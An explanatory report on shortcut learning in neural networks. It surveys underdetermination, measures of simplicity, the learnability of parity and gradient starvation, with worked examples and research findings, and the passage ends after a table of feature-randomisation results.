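# Shortcut learning: why neural networks pick the simplest predictive feature instead of the intended one

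## When the training data fit more than one rule

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model learns a rule that works on data like its training data but fails on other data, because it is not the rule its makers intended. A program that seems to recognise cows may be responding to the grass they stand on, and one that finds pneumonia in chest X-rays may be responding to a metal token that identifies the hospital. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brought together such cases from image recognition, language processing and game-playing. Researchers had previously studied them under separate names, such as "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect" (after a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to its questioner's posture).

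Shortcut learning arises because a finite set of examples fits many rules, and rules that agree on those examples can disagree on other inputs.

### How a classifier learns from examples

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". The most common way to build one is supervised learning, in which people supply many inputs with the right label attached. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which contain many adjustable numbers called weights. The weights determine which output the network gives for each input, and LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare them to knobs in a review of the field for *Nature*.

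Training turns the knobs in small steps:

1. The network receives a small batch of labelled photographs and produces a score for every possible label.
2. A formula called the loss converts the gap between those scores and the right answers into a single number, the error.
3. The training program works out, for each weight, how much the error would rise or fall if that weight went up by a tiny amount. The resulting list of numbers is the gradient.
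4. The program moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, then takes another batch.

Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights until the average error stops falling. The people who set the task convey what they want mainly through the labels. If two settings of the weights give the same scores on the training photographs, they have the same error, even if those scores depend on different properties of the photographs.

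To check how well a network performs, practitioners usually split their data at random, train the network on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest. Statisticians describe the two parts as independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). We will call this check an ordinary test. A network that has merely memorised its training photographs will score poorly on it, because memorising them doesn't help with new ones.

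### Fifty cows and fifty camels

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine a collection of pictures in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A network trained on it fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach, because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. An ordinary test, using pictures from the same collection, cannot catch this error.

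In a more extreme version of the example, the training set has 50 cows, all on grass, and 50 camels, all on sand. A feature is a property of the input that a model can use to predict the label. Here, the animal's outline and the colour of the ground each predict it perfectly. One rule that fits the data labels an image "cow" if the animal is cow-shaped and "camel" otherwise. Another labels it "cow" if the ground is green and "camel" otherwise.

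| Photograph | Number in training set | "Cow-shaped" gives | "Green below" gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 50 | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand | 50 | camel | camel |
| Cow on sand | 0 | cow | camel |
| Camel on grass | 0 | camel | cow |

Both rules score 100% on the training set. They give different answers only in the bottom two rows, where there are no photographs. This is called underdetermination, which means that the available data fit two or more rules that disagree on other inputs.

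Holding back twenty of the hundred photographs for a test changes nothing, and neither does collecting ten thousand more from the same places. Write *R(f)* for the expected error of a rule *f*, its average error over everything the source of the data could produce:

*R(f)* = E[ℓ(*f(X)*, *Y*)]

where *X* is a photograph drawn from the source, *Y* its true label and ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer. If *f* and *g* return the same label for every photograph that the source can produce, the penalties match one by one. So *R(f)* = *R(g)*, and the two rules also tie on any sample, however large.

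According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a test score is a sound estimate of *R(f)* on the source of the test data if those data played no part in building the model, are independent draws from that one source, and are numerous enough. Any larger claim, such as that the model can recognise cows, needs further assumptions. In the example, it would need the assumption that no rule except "cow-shaped" does well on the source, which is false.

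Practitioners create some of this ambiguity themselves when they pool data from different sources. Arjovsky and colleagues consider photographs from two countries, with 80% of the cows on pasture in one and 90% in the other. The link between cows and grass varies by country, which suggests that it is unreliable. Shuffling the two collections together removes this evidence, because nobody can then tell which country each photograph came from. The original data for MNIST, a famous set of handwritten digits, came from different groups of writers, and its creators deliberately mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would be similar.

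### Shortcuts and the tests that expose them

The intended rule is the one that the people who set the task want the model to follow, including on inputs they did not supply. The same photographs can therefore have different intended rules. If a surveyor wanted to tell pasture from desert and renamed the labels on the same hundred photographs, "green below" would be the intended rule and "cow-shaped" would be the mistake. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", but add that people often have clear expectations.

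A shortcut is a rule that predicts well on data like the training data but departs from the intended rule elsewhere. Exposing one requires a shifted test, which uses data where features that went together in training are separated. In the cow and camel example, these are the photographs in the bottom two rows of the table. On those photographs, the "cow-shaped" rule still scores 100%, while the "green below" rule scores zero. On an even mixture of all four rows, "green below" scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

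Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to use position and ignore shape.

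They use the example to sort decision rules into a nested series, each level contained in the one before:

- All possible rules, including useless ones. "Star whenever there is a white pixel" fails even on the training pictures, since moons have white pixels too.
- Rules that fit the training pictures. Some of these fail on new pictures from the same source, which is overfitting.
- Rules that also pass an ordinary test. At least three do: one based on outline, one on position, and one that counts white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars.
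- The intended rule, which passes shifted tests as well. Here it is the rule based on outline.

Shortcuts are the rules that reach the third level but not the fourth. This classification is easier to state than to apply, because a shifted test separates only the features its designers thought to separate. The white-pixel rule would pass a test that moved the shapes but fail one that changed their size. Passing one shifted test therefore rules out only one or a few shortcuts, and the model may still not follow the intended rule.

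Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) note in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that the field still has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. Some researchers define it by failure on shifted data, as this report does. Others count a feature as a shortcut when its link to the label is not causal (grass does not make an animal a cow), or when tiny, malicious changes to the input can disrupt it.

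Li and colleagues propose a measure of their own, which compares pairs of inputs. Take pairs of photographs with the same animal on different ground. Score a pair 1 if the model gives both photographs the same label and 0 if it does not, subtract the score that the true labels would earn, and average the results; call this *S*(ground). Do the same for pairs with different animals on the same ground to get *S*(animal). The shortcut bias is then

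(*S*(animal) − *S*(ground)) / 2

"Green below" gives different labels to a cow on grass and a cow on sand, although their true label is the same, so *S*(ground) = 0 − 1 = −1. It gives the same label to a cow on grass and a camel on grass, although their true labels differ, so *S*(animal) = 1 − 0 = 1. The rule's shortcut bias is 1, the maximum. For "cow-shaped", both *S* values are 0, and so is the bias. The definition is broad. Li and colleagues prove that if a perfectly correct feature exists, any model with accuracy strictly between zero and 100% has some shortcut feature relative to that feature.

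### Ties in real data

The example of the hundred photographs is invented, and real data may not leave much choice between rules. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) looked for cases in working systems where several rules fit equally well. They call a training procedure "underspecified" if it could return many models with equally good scores on an ordinary test.

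The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic. In a standard model, the number of infected people at first grows at the rate β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate of transmission and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, not β and *D* separately. A β of 0.3 with a *D* of 10 days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a *D* of 2 days. Yet about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and under 5% at the peak of the second. D'Amour and colleagues show two fits to the same early data whose predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude. The arbitrary starting value of *D* in the fitting procedure determined which forecast it produced.

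They found the same pattern in medical genetics when they built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye from British genetic data, using different but closely correlated genetic markers. The predictors performed almost equally well on British test data but varied far more on people outside that population. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, so the British results were nearly useless for picking the predictor that would transfer. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) conclude more generally that scores on data like the training data cannot guide the choice of a model for data that differ from it without additional assumptions.

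Model rankings can, however, carry over to new data. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, the best-known collection for image recognition, using the original procedure, models scored 11 to 14% worse on the new pictures but kept the same ranking. This is compatible with the genetic prediction result, because the ImageNet comparison covers models of clearly different quality on new data meant to resemble the old, whereas the genetic predictors were nearly tied and faced a different population. An ordinary test can distinguish a good model from a poor one without showing which of several good models follows the intended rule.

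D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish ties from a problem that people often confuse with them, in which the shortcut fits the data better than the intended rule. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that worry them, and one network for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on the ink. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, so the most accurate rule on such data has to use the ink. A model that ignored the ink would lose accuracy on the ordinary test, whereas a model that followed the intended rule for cows and camels would lose none.

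### Why every learner needs a bias

When the training data fit more than one rule, a learner needs something besides the data to choose between them. In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a learner without such a bias cannot generalise at all. Gordon and desJardins quote his definition of bias as any basis for choosing between generalisations "other than strict consistency with the instances".

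The table of cows and camels is small enough to check this by counting. With four kinds of photograph and two labels, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The training set fixes the label for two kinds, which leaves four rules: "cow-shaped", "green below", "cow only if both" and "cow if either". For a cow on sand, two of these rules give "cow" and two give "camel". The rules also split evenly for a camel on grass. They would do so for every unseen kind, however many there were, because each remaining rule can be paired with another that differs from it only on that kind. A learner that relied only on fit to the data would therefore have no basis for labelling any kind of photograph it had not already seen.

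Whatever makes a learner choose one rule over another when both fit the data is usually called its inductive bias. It need not be intentional. Geirhos and colleagues trace it to the network's architecture, the training data, the loss and the optimisation method. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have learned the position rule for stars and moons. Chance also affects which rule a network learns. D'Amour and colleagues report that networks trained identically except for the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, can learn different shortcuts.

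A recent robot experiment shows that the rule a network learns depends on the network as well as the data. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The training data held two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, so either the instruction or the camera angle was enough to identify the task. The researchers then swapped the viewpoints, which gives the same four combinations as the cows and camels. Some models ignored the instruction and performed the task associated with the camera angle. SmolVLA, a small model trained on the same data, never did. When the researchers replaced its vision-language network, the shortcut generally appeared, and the replacement with the best average benchmark scores still produced a high rate of shortcuts.

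When the training data fit more than one rule, a model's bias can lead it towards the intended rule or away from it, and its general ability is a poor guide to which. Much research describes neural networks as biased towards simple rules, though the measure of simplicity varies. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how the same data can fit more than one rule with an invented colour, "grue", which fits every emerald examined so far as well as "green" does. A bias towards the intended rule is at least possible, since most people who saw the hundred photographs would pick the animal without hesitation. They would do so even though nothing in the photographs marks the animal as the intended feature, which is a fair criticism of the data.

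## What counts as simple for a neural network

Testing the claim that neural networks are biased towards simple rules requires a way to measure simplicity. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists seven definitions that researchers have used and notes that they have reached no consensus. Paren expects the definitions to agree on most ordinary rules, because each reflects how much information it takes to describe a rule, and to disagree mainly on specially constructed ones.

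### Five measures

Rules on short bit strings are useful for comparing the measures because one can list every possible input. Three examples each read three bits and return 0 or 1. "First" returns the first bit, "majority" returns 1 if at least two bits are 1, and "parity" returns 1 if the number of ones is odd.

| Rule | Outputs for 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111 | Flat cuts needed | Average sensitivity |
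|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 0 0 0 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Parity | 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 | 3 | 3 |

The third column counts the straight pieces in the decision boundary, the surface where a model's answer changes. Paren attributes this measure to Shah and colleagues (2020), who defined a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to make the best use of it. The eight possible inputs are the corners of a cube. One flat cut separates the zeros from the ones for "first" and "majority", while parity needs three. Paren criticizes this measure as hard to calculate for anything but toy data.

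A second approach looks at how quickly the output swings up and down as the input changes. A rule whose output varies slowly has a low frequency, like a low note. Rahaman and colleagues showed in 2019 that networks tend to learn the low-frequency parts of a function first. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, use a related quantity called total variation. They move in small steps from one training example *x*₁ to another and add up the changes in the output:

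TV = average of |*f*(*x*₂) − *f*(*x*₁)| + |*f*(*x*₃) − *f*(*x*₂)| + …

An output that rises once from 0 to 1 along the way scores 1, and one that rises and falls five times scores 10.

For strings of bits, the counterpart is sensitivity, which is the number of bits that would change the output if one flipped them singly, averaged over all inputs. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, write it as

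*I*[*f*] = Σᵢ Pr(*f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x* with bit *i* flipped))

For strings of *N* bits, sensitivity is 1 for "first", grows in proportion to √*N* for "majority", and reaches its maximum, *N*, for parity. According to *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022), sensitivity is closely related to several other measures, including the number of tests a decision tree must run to apply the rule. The measures are not interchangeable, though, since "first" and "majority" score the same on flat cuts in the table but differ in sensitivity.

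Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. For a rule about bits, the object is the string of the rule's outputs, written in order as in the table. No algorithm can calculate this length for every string, so researchers use substitutes. A common one is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is the number of entries in a dictionary built from the string's patterns. *Model selection in hybrid quantum neural networks* (2026) explains that a highly repetitive string scores low because a few patterns are enough to describe it.

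The last of the five measures depends directly on the network. Fill the network with random weights, see which rule it computes, and repeat many times. The share of settings that yield rule *f* is

*P*(*f*) = ∫ **1**[network with weights θ computes *f*] *p*(θ) dθ

where *p*(θ) is the distribution of the random weights and **1**[…] is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A rule with a large share is simple in the sense that many settings produce it.

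*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) proposes measuring simplicity by the degree of the polynomial that best represents the network, because description length is hard to calculate for networks. Another candidate is the speed of learning, which can be converted into a code length.

### Why short rules take up more parameter space

There is no obvious reason why a rule with a short description should also occupy a large share of a network's possible settings. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argued from a general result about input-output systems that the two are linked:

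*P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*)

Here *K*(*f*) is an estimate of the rule's Kolmogorov complexity, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the network but not on the rule. If *a* is 1, every ten extra bits of description lower the upper bound on a rule's share by a factor of about 1,000. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) gives an intuition for this. Each extra condition needed to specify a rule excludes some of the remaining weight settings. If each condition excluded half of them, a rule with *k* conditions would keep 2^(−*k*) of the weight settings.

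Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the link by counting how often random settings of a small network produced each rule. The network took seven bits as input, passed them through two layers of 40 units and returned one bit. Seven bits allow 128 inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸ rules, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers drew up to ten billion random settings. If every rule were equally likely, they would almost never have seen the same one twice. Instead, some rules came up many times, and all of these had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The frequencies followed a regular curve, and extending it to all the rules implies that the most common rule is about 39 orders of magnitude more frequent than the least common. Changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference.

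The frequencies also correlated with the length of the shortest logical formula for a rule and with two measures of sensitivity. These measures correlated with each other but differed in which regularities they detected, and Valle Pérez and colleagues left open which of them best captures regularity in the real world. The inequality gives only an upper bound on a rule's frequency, so a short rule can still be rare. It also describes only the form that any bias would take, without proving that a given network is biased.

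The counts come from networks with random weights, so they alone cannot establish which rules training will find. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied how the bias in random networks relates to what trained networks learn. They again used rules on seven bits, training ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and testing them on the other 64. A wider spread of initial weights weakened the bias towards simple rules, so they could vary the bias while keeping the data the same. When the target rule was simple, networks with the usual strong bias generalised well and those with the weaker bias did much worse. A learner that picked at random among the 2⁶⁴ rules fitting the training half did no better than chance. All of them did badly on very complex targets.

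Even the weaker bias gave the simplest rules about 10²⁵ times the average share of settings. It failed because the number of rules with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2^*K*. In the strongly biased network, each rule's share shrinks with *K* at about the same rate, so a random setting is about equally likely to give a rule of any complexity. In the weakly biased network, each rule's share shrinks more slowly than the number of rules grows, so nearly all settings give complex rules.

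Mingard and colleagues then combined these shares with the data to predict the results of training:

*P*(*K* | data) ∝ *P*(*K*) × (1 − ε(*K*))^*m*

*P*(*K*) is the share of settings that give rules of complexity *K*, ε(*K*) is the error rate of the best rules at that complexity, and *m* is the number of training examples. The second factor is the chance that a rule with that error rate gets all *m* examples right. The predictions captured the main trends in what networks learned from 1,000 random starts.

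The same reasoning gives a simple result for the hundred cows and camels. When two rules both fit the training data perfectly, the data factor is 1 for each, and only their shares differ:

*P*("green below" | data) / *P*("cow-shaped" | data) = *P*("green below") / *P*("cow-shaped")

If "green below" took up a thousand times as many settings, a learner that sampled settings at random until one fitted the photographs would find it a thousand times as often. Gradient descent does not sample this way, but Mingard and colleagues report evidence that the two procedures give similar results to a first approximation. They accept that gradient descent may add biases of its own. They saw the same pattern of weaker bias and worse generalisation on photographs and handwritten digits, but those systems were too large for the full calculation.

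### Colour against shape

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on images of simple coloured figures on a black background. In the training set, the figures' colour, shape, size and orientation changed together, so any one of these features was enough to predict the label every time. The test set contained every combination of the features. On it, a network that used only colour would score 100% when the labels were based on colour and 33% (chance, with three labels) when they were based on shape.

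Three quite different types of network all relied mainly on colour, scoring close to 100% on the colour labels, and ten random starts gave similar results. Two of the types ignored the other features almost completely, while the third, a convolutional network called ResNet20, also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed colour from the predictive features, the networks relied mainly on size instead. On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of these features fully accounted for the networks' training accuracy, which suggests that the networks had also found an unlabelled feature.

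Scimeca and colleagues explain the results by the volume of parameter space that each solution occupies. They could not count parameter settings as in the seven-bit experiments, so they randomly shifted the weights of networks that each relied on one feature, then retrained them on the ambiguous pictures. Networks that relied on colour returned to colour even after large shifts. Those that relied on shape, size or orientation increasingly switched to colour as the shifts grew. They also traced a path through parameter space from a colour solution to an orientation solution, along which every network fitted the training data. Most networks along the path relied on colour.

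To estimate the Kolmogorov complexity of each feature, they looked for the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn to label the training pictures by it with under 1% error:

| Feature | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

Colour is simpler than shape both in the number of parameters it needs and in how large a shift in the weights its solutions survive, and the networks learned colour over shape. Counting straight pieces would presumably give the same order, because a weighted sum of the red, green and blue values is enough to tell the colour of a figure on a black background, whereas no such sum can identify a shape that may appear anywhere, at any size and angle. The order of shape and size depends on the measure. Size needs fewer parameters, but solutions based on shape survived larger shifts.

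The parameter counts are weaker evidence than they look, because they come from one of the three types of network that the experiment was meant to explain. They show that colour is easy for a small ResNet20, which is close to what the researchers had already observed. The tests with shifted weights have a similar weakness, since they only cover weights near those of a few trained networks.

### Parity is short but hard to learn

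Colour and shape differ so much in difficulty that most measures of simplicity would probably rank them in the same order. Parity is harder to rank because it has a short description but the highest possible sensitivity.

Paren trained networks on a version of the parity task in which only half of the input bits count, and the network has to discover which half. With 16 input bits, there are 12,870 ways to choose eight, so specifying the right choice takes fewer than 14 bits of information. With 22 input bits, it takes fewer than 20. Storing 8,000 arbitrary labels takes 8,000 bits. If description length decided what networks learn, they should find the parity rule in both cases long before they memorised the labels.

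On 16-bit strings, both a plain layered network and a transformer (the architecture behind most current language models) learned the rule from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all possible inputs, and applied it perfectly to new strings. On 22-bit strings, with the same number of examples and an equally long training run, the transformer got 82% of the training labels right but only 51% of the test labels, where guessing gives 50%. It had memorised most of the answers instead of learning a rule less than six bits longer than the rule for 16-bit strings. The plain network learned the 22-bit rule when Paren gave it 80,000 examples. The two networks differed in size and training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

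Parity is hard for gradient descent because tracking only some of the relevant bits doesn't improve accuracy. If the answer depends on eight bits, a network that tracks seven still does no better than chance, since the eighth reverses the answer half the time. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that when a transformer does fit a highly sensitive rule such as parity, its weights lie in a very steep minimum, where a small change ruins the fit.

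Sensitivity and the share of parameter settings therefore predict the difficulty of parity better than description length does, but these two measures can also give different rankings. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, prove that for long enough inputs, almost every parameter setting of a transformer yields a rule with some "safe" strings, for which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Parity has no safe strings, and neither does "first", because flipping the first bit always changes its output. Both rules therefore have a zero share of the parameter space in this limit. Yet "first" has a very short description and a sensitivity of only 1, and in the researchers' experiments transformers learned it reliably at moderate lengths while failing to learn parity. This is consistent with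 the theorem, which applies only beyond some length, but it means that a rule's share in the limit is a poor guide to whether a network can learn it from inputs of ordinary size.

### Short in which language?

A description is always in some language, and a rule that is short in one may be long in another. The usual defence of Kolmogorov complexity is the invariance theorem, which *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) sets out in its appendix. For any two general-purpose programming languages *U* and *V*, there is a constant *c* such that, for every object *x*,

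|*K*_U(*x*) − *K*_V(*x*)| ≤ *c*

The constant is roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. It does not depend on *x*, so it hardly matters when descriptions are very long.

However, shortcut rules are often short enough for *c* to affect which rule counts as simpler. Suppose that *c* is 1,000 bits, and that in one language "green below" takes 50 bits and "cow-shaped" takes 400. The order could be reversed in a second language that has a built-in command for recognising the outline of a cow but none for averaging colours. The theorem guarantees that two languages rank a pair of rules in the same order only if the rules' lengths differ by more than 2*c*. For rules closer in length than that, "simpler" is defined only relative to a chosen language.

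What counts as simple for a neural network depends largely on its architecture and the format of its input, much as the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Each pixel of a photograph records colour directly, for example, but a network has to combine many pixels to find an outline. Theorists have tried to connect this kind of simplicity to Kolmogorov complexity. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that, for one idealised type of network, the smallest total size of the weights that can produce a string is proportional to *K*/log *K*, where *K* is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. The result holds only as *K* grows towards infinity, so it can't be used to tell which of two short rules is simpler. It also applies only to the smallest weights that would work, which training may not find.

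Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, gives a further reason not to equate "simple" with "short". It studies Bayesian learning, in which the learner weighs all settings of a model by how well they fit. With *n* examples, the learner favours regions of parameter space with a low value of

*nL* + λ log *n*

where *L* is the average error and λ, the learning coefficient, measures complexity. In an ordinary statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters, so counting parameters is a fair way to measure simplicity. In a neural network, many different settings give the same outputs, and λ can be much smaller. It describes how fast the volume of good settings shrinks as the tolerance for error tightens, and it depends on the data as well as the network.

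In computer programs, for example, λ can differ from length. Suppose each symbol in a program has some chance of being misread. A symbol that matters normally adds at most 1/2 to λ. If the program still gives the right answer after one misreading of that symbol, the symbol adds at most 1/3, and if it does so after two, at most 1/4. The learner will therefore favour an error-tolerant program over a less tolerant one with the same length and outputs. This is a good objection to treating "simple" as "short", but it doesn't establish what trained networks favour. Nobody yet understands well how Bayesian learning relates to gradient descent, or knows whether training favours error correction.

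### Tasks that the usual bias does not suit

If the architecture acts as a language, changing it should change which rules are simple. Teney and colleagues tested this by altering the activation function, a fixed curve that each unit applies to the sum of its inputs before passing on the result. The standard choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For each task, they searched for new curves by repeatedly training networks from scratch and adjusting the curve to improve accuracy on held-out data.

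For classifying images, the search found almost nothing better. When it started from ReLU, it arrived at a slightly smoothed version that engineers already use widely. On other tasks, the new curves helped, and the better networks computed more complex rules, as measured by total variation:

- Asked to return a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten labels, networks did worse with ReLU and improved clearly with the new curves.
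- On 16 collections of data in table form, such as electricity records, standard networks generally lost to decision trees. The new curves closed the gap by allowing sudden jumps in the output, although some tables still favoured simple rules.
- On a set of 22 arithmetic tasks, many of which involve repeating patterns, a single curve designed for all of them raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%.

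Teney and colleagues conclude that the usual bias comes largely from design choices that engineers refined on image classification, and that this is why it suits images. They used small, plain networks, and larger architectures may already offset the bias in other ways.

Peters and colleagues found a case where the bias does harm even though the network scores well on an ordinary test. They trained transformers on strings with some bits flipped at random, but kept the labels from the original strings. For many randomly chosen rules, the transformers reached nearly the best possible accuracy on new noisy strings but failed on clean ones. Noise tends to make a less sensitive rule the best predictor, and the transformers learned that rule instead of the one that generated the labels.

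Teney and colleagues tested shortcut learning with collages that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. In training, both halves predicted the label. A standard ReLU network relied entirely on the digit, and it scored 10%, which is chance, when only the photograph was informative. Changing the activation function, but not the training images or method, shifted the network towards the photograph. However, the researchers had searched for this function using held-out collages in which only the photograph predicted the label, so the search depended on their knowing which feature they intended. Even then, the network did worse on the photographs than one trained on them without predictive digits, and after long enough training it relied mainly on the digits again.

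## Why gradient descent settles on the simplest of several sufficient features

When two features each predict every label, the one that reduces the error faster gets ahead, because each step of gradient descent makes the largest changes to the weights that reduce the error fastest. This leaves less error for the other feature to reduce. Simple rules also take up a larger share of parameter space, but that does not by itself explain which feature training picks, because gradient descent adjusts the weights step by step rather than drawing them at random.

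### A model with two weights

The smallest example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1, and two features, *x*₁ = 2*y* and *x*₂ = *y*. Both predict the label perfectly, but *x*₁ is twice as large, so call it the strong feature and *x*₂ the weak one. The model computes a score

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The usual loss for a two-way choice is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−*ys*)), which falls towards zero as the score becomes more confidently right. Its gradient contains a factor *r* = 1/(1 + e^(*ys*)), the remaining error, which is one half when the score is zero and almost nothing when the model is confident and right. Each step of size η changes the weights as follows:

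*w*₁ increases by 2η*r*, and *w*₂ increases by η*r*

With both weights starting at zero and η = 0.4, training begins like this:

| Steps taken | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | *ys* | Remaining error *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 1.54 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 1.89 | 0.13 |

The strong feature's weight is always twice the weak feature's, and its input is also twice as large, so it supplies four fifths of the score however long training lasts. If the strong feature were *a* times as large as the weak one, it would supply *a*²/(*a*² + 1) of the score, which is 99% when *a* is 10.

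On a shifted test where the two features disagree, this model's predictions always match the strong feature. The model has still learned something about the weak feature, because it classifies every example correctly from that feature alone when the strong one is missing (*x*₁ = 0).

A network with several layers multiplies weights together, which widens the gap. Suppose each feature passes through two weights in a row, all starting at 0.01. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight in its pair, so the weights grow exponentially, and the strong feature's weights grow at twice the rate of the weak feature's. By the time the strong feature's weights have grown a hundredfold, to 1, the weak feature's have grown only tenfold, to 0.1. The products are 1 and 0.01, so the strong feature supplies more than 99% of the score.

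### Gradient starvation

The 2018 paper *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* introduced the term "gradient starvation" for its finding that the most frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) extended the idea to features that differ in strength. Once a network classifies an example correctly using one feature, that example contributes little to the gradient, so the network learns little from the example's other features.

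Their formal definition concerns the end of training. Let *s*₁ be the strength of feature 1 and *z*₂* the network's final response to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

d*z*₂* / d(*s*₁²) < 0

that is, if making feature 1 stronger leaves the network responding less to feature 2. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens when feature 1 is the stronger of the two and the features are slightly coupled, meaning that they occur in some of the same examples. The proof assumes two classes, a penalty on large weights, and a network so wide that its output is approximately a linear function of its weights. "Feature" here means a direction in a matrix calculated from the untrained network, which need not match anything a person would name, such as colour or outline.

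Their simplest experiment used points on a plane and a network with 500 hidden units. A curved boundary could separate the two classes, and the network learned one that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could barely separate the classes. The network now used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training did not restore the curved boundary, nor did a different optimiser, a different architecture or several standard methods for preventing overfitting.

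Pezeshki and colleagues also discuss a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network that learns to follow the arrows can get every example right, so it has no error left to learn chess from. They see no harm in learning the arrows if the network also learns chess. Starvation can even be useful, since it may keep a network from fitting weak features that are predictive only by chance in the training set.

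A remedy called spectral decoupling penalises large scores instead of large weights. The researchers tested it on coloured digits, training networks to tell 0–4 from 5–9. The digit's shape could predict at most 75% of the labels because a quarter of them were wrong. Colour matched the label in 80 to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Standard training scored 23.7% on the test and spectral decoupling 68.4%, although the researchers used the test images to choose the settings. Both networks still learned the colour rule, since each scored 9.4% on blank coloured images, close to the 10% expected from colour alone. But the standard network gave colour such large scores that shape could not outweigh it.

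Yunis (2026) points out in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* that this remedy depends on the strong feature making some mistakes. The two-weight model shows why, since a penalty on the score changes both weights in proportion to their inputs, just as the loss does, so the weights stay in the ratio 2 to 1.

### Slabs, digits and photographs

The two features in the two-weight model differ only in size. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data whose features differ in simplicity, measured by the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary. Their "linear" feature is a number between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so a single cut separates the classes. A "slab" feature is a number whose range is divided into alternating bands of positive and negative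 examples. Five bands need four cuts, and seven need six.

One of their training sets had 50 features, one linear and 49 with five bands. Another had one feature with five bands and 49 with seven. Each feature alone was enough to predict every label. The researchers also made an image version by placing a handwritten digit from MNIST above a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck.

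Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network used by randomising them one group at a time. Randomising a feature means replacing its value in each test example with the value from another example drawn at random, which breaks its link to the label. They measured performance by the AUC, which shows how well the network's scores separate the two classes (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

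| Training data | AUC with simplest feature randomised | AUC with all other features randomised |
|---|---|---|
| One linear, 49 five-band | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One five-band, 49 seven-band | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Digit and photograph | 0.50–0.53 | 1.00 |

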